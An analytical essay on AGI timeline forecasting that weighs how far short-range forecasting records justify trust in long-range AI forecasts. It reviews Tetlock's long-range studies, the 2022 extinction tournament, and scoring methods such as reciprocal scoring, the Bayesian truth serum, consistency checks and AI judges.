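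*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the best direct evidence, which comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could not score until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers used the Brier score to compare specialists in each topic with well-educated people from other fields.

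| Topic | Years ahead | Specialists | Others | Base rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate over longer periods but still beat the base rate after 25 years. Errors grew 2.5 times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other people throughout, but border specialists never were.

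The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from being better at distinguishing countries that would become nuclear powers from those that wouldn't. For countries that did so within 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72%, and the others gave 52%. Both groups were well calibrated, with a typical gap of about five percentage points between their forecasts and how often the events happened. That is encouraging, but good calibration was easier than it sounds because most of the events were unlikely and 65% of all answers were zero.

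These results give some reason to trust people who were accurate early on, but only with caution. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Pakistan's tests followed India's. The forecasts were also cumulative, so anyone who expected Pakistan to test a weapon within five years got credit for it again at 10 and 25 years. For the 1997 group, every new nuclear power appeared within ten years, so the remaining 15 years tested only whether people had avoided false alarms.

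The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid, whereas AI in 2026 is changing quickly and is far from settled. They also compared groups, so the scores don't show whether the individuals who did best on five-year forecasts also did best on 25-year ones.

### Long-range forecasts and theories

Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The last column below shows how strongly their answers correlated with the belief that nuclear deterrence is robust. A correlation of −1 would mean that people with more faith in deterrence always gave lower probabilities, in exact proportion.

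| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Others | Correlation with faith in deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | −0.55 |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | −0.68 |
| 50 | 29% | 30% | −0.72 |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | −0.77 |

The specialists had better records on nuclear proliferation than the other group, and they gave lower chances of nuclear war over the next 10 and 25 years. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group was more skilled doesn't help choose between their long-range forecasts. People's beliefs about deterrence mattered to their forecasts at every horizon, and apparently more at the longer ones, although 34 people are too few to be sure of the trend.

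AGI dates seem to depend on theory in a similar way. An April 2026 report by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND links the main positions to beliefs about current methods. People who think today's methods need only gradual improvement tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs some new designs expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will reach a fundamental limit expect it in the 2050s or later. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores tests these theories only weakly, because all three are compatible with another year of progress.

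Long-range forecasts also require a step that short ones don't. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is

$$1-(1-0.10)^5\approx 0.41$$

When people in Tetlock's study gave a chance of 10% or more for five years, their probabilities for later dates were usually lower than this formula implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to it. Someone can therefore be accurate about the next five years and still be wrong about later dates because they fail to add up the risk. For AGI, they also have to judge whether the yearly chance will rise or fall, which a short-range question doesn't test.

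### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allowed a more direct test of the inference, because the same people answered short-range questions and estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

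The comparison between experts and superforecasters supports the same conclusion. Their short-range accuracy was almost identical, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.4%, while domain experts put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views.

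Waiting will not settle this disagreement either. If humanity survives to 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only $0.996/0.97\approx1.03$ to 1.

A correlation near zero means that, in this tournament, knowing who was accurate didn't tell you who was worried. It doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. One reason is that short-range scores contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation. If a share $R$ of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of $r$ will on average show up as

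$$r\sqrt{R}$$

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation and its true correlation with beliefs about risk is 0.3, the expected correlation in the tournament would be only 0.15. With all 169 participants in the analysis, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the researchers would have had only an even chance of detecting it.

The participants were also mostly good forecasters, which makes differences in skill harder to see. A study of only tall basketball players might find little connection between height and success. And accurate forecasters might be closer to the truth without being more or less worried on average. If the truth were near the middle of everyone's estimates, they would cluster there, and the correlation would still be zero. A better test would compare how much people disagree within each accuracy group.

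Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100. The main question is whether those beliefs are right, and the inference assumes that they are.

### Two kinds of expertise

Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody can yet assess calibration on AGI, partly because no forecast of its date has been resolved. They add that a person can be well calibrated on a clear, short-range question, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a certain test by 2025, and poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. They also argue that AI researchers may forecast poorly despite knowing the subject, and that superforecasters, who are good at forecasting, may not know it. The RAND report finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group deserves.

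This argument is mostly right, though one piece of its evidence, Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, is mistaken. The claim about weighting is also slightly too strong, because the experts' better forecasts on the 2022 tournament's AI questions are some evidence in their favour, even if they amount to little more than one result.

We still can't tell from that evidence how to weight their AGI dates. An AI researcher may have predicted benchmark results better by knowing which models were about to come out, and that knowledge would help very little in predicting 2045. Inside knowledge evidently doesn't settle the matter either, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

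### Milestones that are easy to specify

Forecasters have usually predicted recent AI milestones too late, but this may not justify moving their AGI dates earlier by a similar amount. As Cotra pointed out, tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easy for AI. Question writers favour exams, coding problems and mathematical proofs because people can check the answers, which also makes it easier to train models on them. AI may therefore reach the milestones in forecasting questions earlier than it reaches other abilities that AGI requires.

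Scores on the exam-style questions in Metaculus' stronger checklist rose quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with around 90% for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. But when researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the test was in its training data. A forecaster who expected slower progress was wrong about the score but may have been closer to right about the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

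Suppose AGI requires ten abilities. Five are easy to specify, and forecasters expect AI to reach them in 2032, but it reaches them in 2028. The other five are hard to specify, and forecasters expect AI to reach them in 2045. Every forecast that can be checked by then is four years too late. Applying the same correction to AGI would move its forecast date from 2045 to 2041, even though nobody has learned anything about the five hard abilities that determine that date.

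This explanation fits mathematics well, since a computer can check a proof and the largest forecasting errors were about famous proofs. It doesn't explain why forecasters also greatly underestimated revenue, since developers can't train a model directly to bring in $30 billion. The choice of questions probably exaggerates how far forecasters have underestimated AI, but it can't be the whole explanation.

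### AI forecasters as a test

AI forecasting systems provide a newer test of whether skill carries over between subjects. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions that all had answers within months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points a question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. They had won the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, by 20 points a question.

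According to Alexander, AI forecasters were matching or beating the best humans on ordinary questions by November. Most of the leading systems came from specialised start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

Yet the AI forecasters underestimated AI progress just as people did, including on a question about the Millennium Prize problems in the summer of 2026. That question had a deadline less than a year away and fairly clear terms, so neither a long horizon nor vague wording can explain the error. The change of subject was apparently enough to make their forecasts worse. The form of a question can matter too. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. Many AGI forecasts are conditional, because they assume that no government or company will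 deliberately slow development.

The AI systems' errors aren't fully independent of people's, because the systems learned from text that people wrote and some use methods that people recommended. Metaculus, for example, tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most elections and wars, but it could make forecasts consistently too slow for a technology that keeps changing quickly.

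If the forecasters' method is at fault, they could correct it by giving more weight to recent trends in AI, and their AGI dates would probably move earlier. If the experts who see no problem are right, good forecasters may have had a run of surprises with related causes, and their method would not need correcting.

How likely is such a run? Suppose that each year there is an even chance of AI progress being faster than the median forecast. If the years are independent, the chance of five fast years in a row is about 3%. But if each fast year makes the next one 80% likely to be fast as well, it is

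$$0.5\times0.8^4\approx0.20$$

which is hardly remarkable. However, this defence works better for many errors in one year than for errors over several years. Forecasters see each year's results before making the next year's forecasts. If a fast year really makes another one 80% likely, they should raise their forecasts until the chance of a further surprise in the same direction is back to 50%.

A flaw in the method therefore seems the more likely explanation, though the lists of failures that Alexander and others rely on are not random samples. The size of the flaw is much harder to judge. An adjustment that would have corrected last year's benchmark forecasts could be far too large or too small for a forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2040s.

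### How much trust a record earns

A poor short-range record is a better reason to trust someone's AGI date less than a good record is to trust it more. Forecasting AGI is harder than forecasting next year's events, so someone who can't do the easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one, while many people can do only the easier one.

Suppose 20% of forecasters are reliable about AGI dates. Of those, 90% have a good short-range record, and so do 60% of the unreliable ones. Then

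$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{good record})=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}\approx27\%$$

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{poor record})=\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.4}\approx6\%$$

The good record raises the chance by only 7 points, while the poor one cuts it by more than two thirds. The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a good short-range record is common among people who are unreliable about AGI. This assumes the record is a fair test. Someone who missed five linked benchmark questions may have made only one mistake, and someone who lost points on election questions may still understand AI.

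A poor record is also better evidence of how far to trust a forecaster's date for AGI than of whether that date is too early or too late. If someone's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the obvious response is to widen their range for AGI in both directions.

Forecasters can earn more trust if they explain how they reached their date and the explanation makes claims that people can check before that date. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that the assumptions behind later AGI dates would need revising if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research. They also warn that such automation might only sustain the present pace of progress.

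Some models predict AGI from the computing power that developers use to train AI. Suppose a model puts AGI at the point where this power passes a certain threshold, and expects the power to quadruple every year. Anyone can check the growth annually, and a forecaster who gets it wrong should lose credibility. The threshold is harder to check. Some models base it on the computing capacity of the human brain, and estimates of that differ by several powers of ten. If the threshold is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the date is uncertain by

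$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4}\approx5\text{ years}$$

or by ten years if computing power only doubles annually. A forecaster could predict the growth perfectly for a decade without reducing that uncertainty at all.

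## Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

A forecaster's record on other questions is only indirect evidence about their AGI forecast, and direct evidence may be decades away. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to score the forecast itself before anyone knows the outcome. Some methods compare it with what other people say, and others compare it with the forecaster's own answers to related questions.

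### Problems with waiting

Scoring people when AGI arrives can distort what they say beforehand. Suppose a question closes in twenty years, and a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first ten years and a 20% chance of arriving in the second ten. The organisers score the forecast when AGI arrives, or at the end if it doesn't, and the forecaster cares 50% more about a score in the first decade than about one at the end. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that the best answer under the Brier score is then

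$$\frac{0.40+0.20\times0.50}{1+0.20\times0.50}\approx0.45$$

and not the honest 40%. Only AGI's arrival can bring an early score, so an impatient forecaster gives that case extra weight.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus. They compared 775 questions with fixed dates, such as elections, with 798 that could settle early only if the event happened. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date events happened, but only 17.1% of the others. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's answers across the two sets. However, forecasters who honestly expect events sooner than they happen would produce the same gap, so impatience is only one possible explanation.

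Rewards can also push forecasts the other way. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who estimates a firm's chance of going bankrupt and is paid by the firm afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser has a reason to say zero. Someone who thinks AGI would make money worthless, or kill everyone, has a similar reason to understate the chance of AGI.

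### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Suppose team B's median forecast is a 45% chance of AGI by 2040. A member of team A who predicted a median of 40% gets a penalty of $(0.40-0.45)^2=0.0025$, while one who predicted 10% gets 0.1225. The organisers can calculate both penalties as soon as the forecasts are in.

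The members of the two teams want to give the same answer but can't talk to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer, whichever it is. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, their best choice is to do it too. That last condition is hard to meet for AGI because well-informed people disagree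 widely about when it will arrive.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a control group had prizes drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

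| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for best estimates and slightly worse for full ranges. Both methods did better than the control group. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, not one another, and the superforecasters' own prizes depended on the actual outcomes. In a tournament about AGI, neither team's prizes would depend on outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that people will work hard to predict a well-informed panel, but much weaker evidence about two teams predicting each other.

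A second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters, who estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the true number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Anyone close to the consensus would have got a good reciprocal score for a forecast that was far too low.

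Shared error is the most serious weakness for AGI forecasts. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect one another to be biased. This argument is less convincing for AI, where superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. If a forecaster believes AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects the other team's median to be 20%, they can expect a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 50% and none for reporting 20%.

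Private information causes a similar problem, since it's worth using only if the other team has it too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some useful article, the chance that they all miss it is only $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$. But if only one person finds it, the team's median will barely move unless that person convinces the others. Large teams also wouldn't help an AI company's employee who has seen a secret model, because the other team couldn't learn about it by searching.

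Forecasters might also cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than true ones. People paid a flat fee were more honest. Cheating was unusually easy in this game because the same people played many rounds. Anonymous teams would make it harder.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. With only nine experts, one or two people could have caused the increase. The superforecasters' growing agreement is weak evidence that they were getting closer to the truth, because the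 scoring rewarded agreement.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend asking people to give their own forecast and to predict the other team's forecast. A gap between the two would identify people who disagree with the expected consensus. Asking both questions would preserve minority views that a single question might hide, but it wouldn't show who was right.

### Bayesian truth serum

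Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to reward honesty even from people who expect to be in the minority. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of people will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula. If $x_k$ is the share of people who choose answer $k$, and $y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, everyone who chose $k$ scores

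$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

People also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 100 researchers say whether AGI is more likely than not by 2040, and 40 say yes. Those who say yes predict that 50% will agree with them, and those who say no predict that only 20% will say yes. The geometric means are

$$y_{\text{yes}}=0.5^{0.4}\times0.2^{0.6}\approx0.29$$

$$y_{\text{no}}=0.5^{0.4}\times0.8^{0.6}\approx0.66$$

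"Yes" scores $\ln(0.40/0.29)\approx0.33$ and "no" scores $\ln(0.60/0.66)\approx-0.10$. The minority wins because its answer was more common than people had predicted.

Before the results are in, both sides have a reason to be honest. Someone who believes "yes" expects 50% of people to say yes, and knows that those who believe "no" will predict fewer. They therefore expect the average prediction to be below 50%, which would make "yes" surprisingly common. Someone who believes "no" can reason the same way about "no". The reasoning works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

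The proof that honesty is the best strategy needs stronger assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about the population and update them by the rules of probability, so that people with the same opinion make the same predictions. The sample must be large, and everyone must expect the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec accept that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, AI researchers who make the same forecast for 2040 may still have very different ideas of what their colleagues think.

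Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. Some participants heard that the scoring system rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would win $25. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up items than the control group but about as many real ones. This held even when they could earn ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

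Lehmann objects that most such studies test what happens when people are told that honesty is rewarded, which could make them more honest even without a scoring formula. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is a better test, because people received no explanation but saw their scores as they went along. They claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as the survey progressed, which suggests that the scores themselves had some effect. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business yet.

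Even if the Bayesian truth serum works perfectly, it rewards sincere opinions, which may be wrong. A related method treats the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than respondents predicted, as the likely truth. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree, while people who know better say no and expect to be in the minority. "No" is therefore more common than predicted. The method depends on some respondents knowing the answer, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

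### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible in a single person's answers. The probability of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the probability by 2030, or higher than the probability by 2050. A milestone that includes another can't be more likely than the one it includes.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2040, and a 20% chance that it will be able to do every office job by then. Changing both answers to 25% lowers the total Brier penalty whatever happens.

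| What AI can do by 2040 | Penalty for 30% and 20% | Penalty for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Every office job, but not every job | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Every job | 1.130 | 1.125 |

Incoherence therefore proves that a forecaster could have done better, without waiting for 2040. But it doesn't show which of the two numbers was wrong. The forecaster may, for example, have thought hard about office jobs and guessed carelessly about the rest.

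Participants in the XPT made errors like this. Hadshar compares the tournament's medians, in the first two rows below, with answers to a later survey.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparably profound effect | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
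| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous record | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |
| The same growth in output | 3% by 2100 | 10% by 2100 |

The last two rows contradict each other, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If everyone's figure for 2100 had been at least as high as their figure for 2070, the medians would have been in that order too. So if the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

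The answers about AGI are harder to judge. Replacing all human labour sounds like a stricter standard than persuading Bostrom that AGI exists, so its lower probability makes some sense. But the superforecasters' figures imply at least an 8% chance that Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2050 and that AI still won't meet the labour standard by 2070. The experts' figures imply at least a 20% chance. These gaps are possible if Bostrom accepts a much weaker definition, though they seem large. ChatGPT came out during the survey, which should have raised the later figures if it had any effect.

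The wording of the answer also mattered. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, yet 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The extra two years can't plausibly explain these differences. But the survey offered no reward for accuracy, so people may not have checked carefully that their answers were consistent.

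Consistency checks can't settle disagreements between groups. Metaculus and the tournament's superforecasters disagreed about AI without either group contradicting itself. In October 2022, Metaculus' median dates were 2028 for its weaker AGI question and 2040 for its stronger one. The tournament's four tests were harder than the weaker question and easier than the stronger one, but superforecasters expected an AI to pass them in 2060.

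Passing the checks is weak evidence of skill. Someone who gives AGI a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of arriving by 2030, 2040 and 2050 is consistent, and so is someone who says 90%, 95% and 99%. Forecasters who know about the checks can also put their numbers in the right order without thinking any harder about AGI.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is a question that people can settle soon and whose answer should change their AGI forecast. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend indicators that are closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another, so that each adds information.

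One way to measure an indicator's value is to ask how much its answer is expected to improve the AGI forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a probability $p$ by 2040. The indicator has a probability $q$ of turning out "yes", which would change the forecast to $p_1$, while "no" would change it to $p_0$. The expected improvement in the Brier score is

$$q(p_1-p)^2+(1-q)(p_0-p)^2$$

Here are two invented indicators for a forecaster who starts at 40%:

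| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of "yes" | AGI forecast if "yes" | AGI forecast if "no" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long software projects without help | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.040 |
| AI sets a new record on a mathematics benchmark | 95% | 41% | 21% | 0.002 |

The first indicator would reduce the expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.20. The second would reduce it by about a twentieth as much, because the forecaster is already almost sure of the answer. A "no" would change the forecast a lot, but is unlikely.

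The calculation depends on the forecaster's opinion of what each answer would mean. Someone who thinks AGI requires a completely new method might give AGI the same 15% chance whether or not AI completes the software projects, so the indicator has no value for that person. Experts often choose indicators by intuition, and nobody can fully check whether they chose well until AGI arrives or the deadline passes.

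Organisers can still check part of the reasoning in 2028. If AI has completed the projects and the forecaster's estimate is still 40%, the forecaster should be able to name other news that cancelled out the expected increase. Otherwise, either the original 60% was wrong or the forecaster has failed to update. This tests whether forecasters follow their stated reasoning, which a short-range accuracy score doesn't measure.

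### Leaving the verdict to a later AI

Another proposal is to let a future, more capable AI settle today's unclear questions. For example, it might decide whether GPT-6 Astra could do most economically valuable work better than people in 2026. A resolution council could do the same, but an AI might be able to examine far more evidence and grade thousands of vague predictions at little cost.

Forecasters would then have to predict the judge. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Astra met the standard. They expect the judge to say "yes" 90% of the time if it did and 20% of the time if it didn't. Their best answer is

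$$0.30\times0.90+0.70\times0.20=0.41$$

instead of 30%. As with reciprocal scoring, the reward depends on someone else's opinion. The judge might also be unsure and give only a probability.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a further problem, because the AI meant to judge them may not be built in time, and that also depends on AI progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 70% chance of an AI capable of judging the question by 2060, including every case in which AGI arrives by 2040. If the organisers cancel the question when no such judge exists by 2060, the forecaster gets the best expected score by answering $0.40/0.70\approx57\%$ instead of 40%, even if the judge would be perfectly accurate. The organisers could avoid this by naming a human panel to decide in 2060 if no such AI exists.

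Nobody would get feedback until the judge existed, which might be too late to improve forecasts of AGI. For claims about what AI can do now, organisers could get answers sooner by checking a random sample. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. If organisers collect forecasts on 100 claims and then run careful trials of five at random, forecasters have a reason to answer all 100 honestly. A claim's chance of being tested must not depend on whether it is true, so organisers can't test only the claims that look easiest to confirm.
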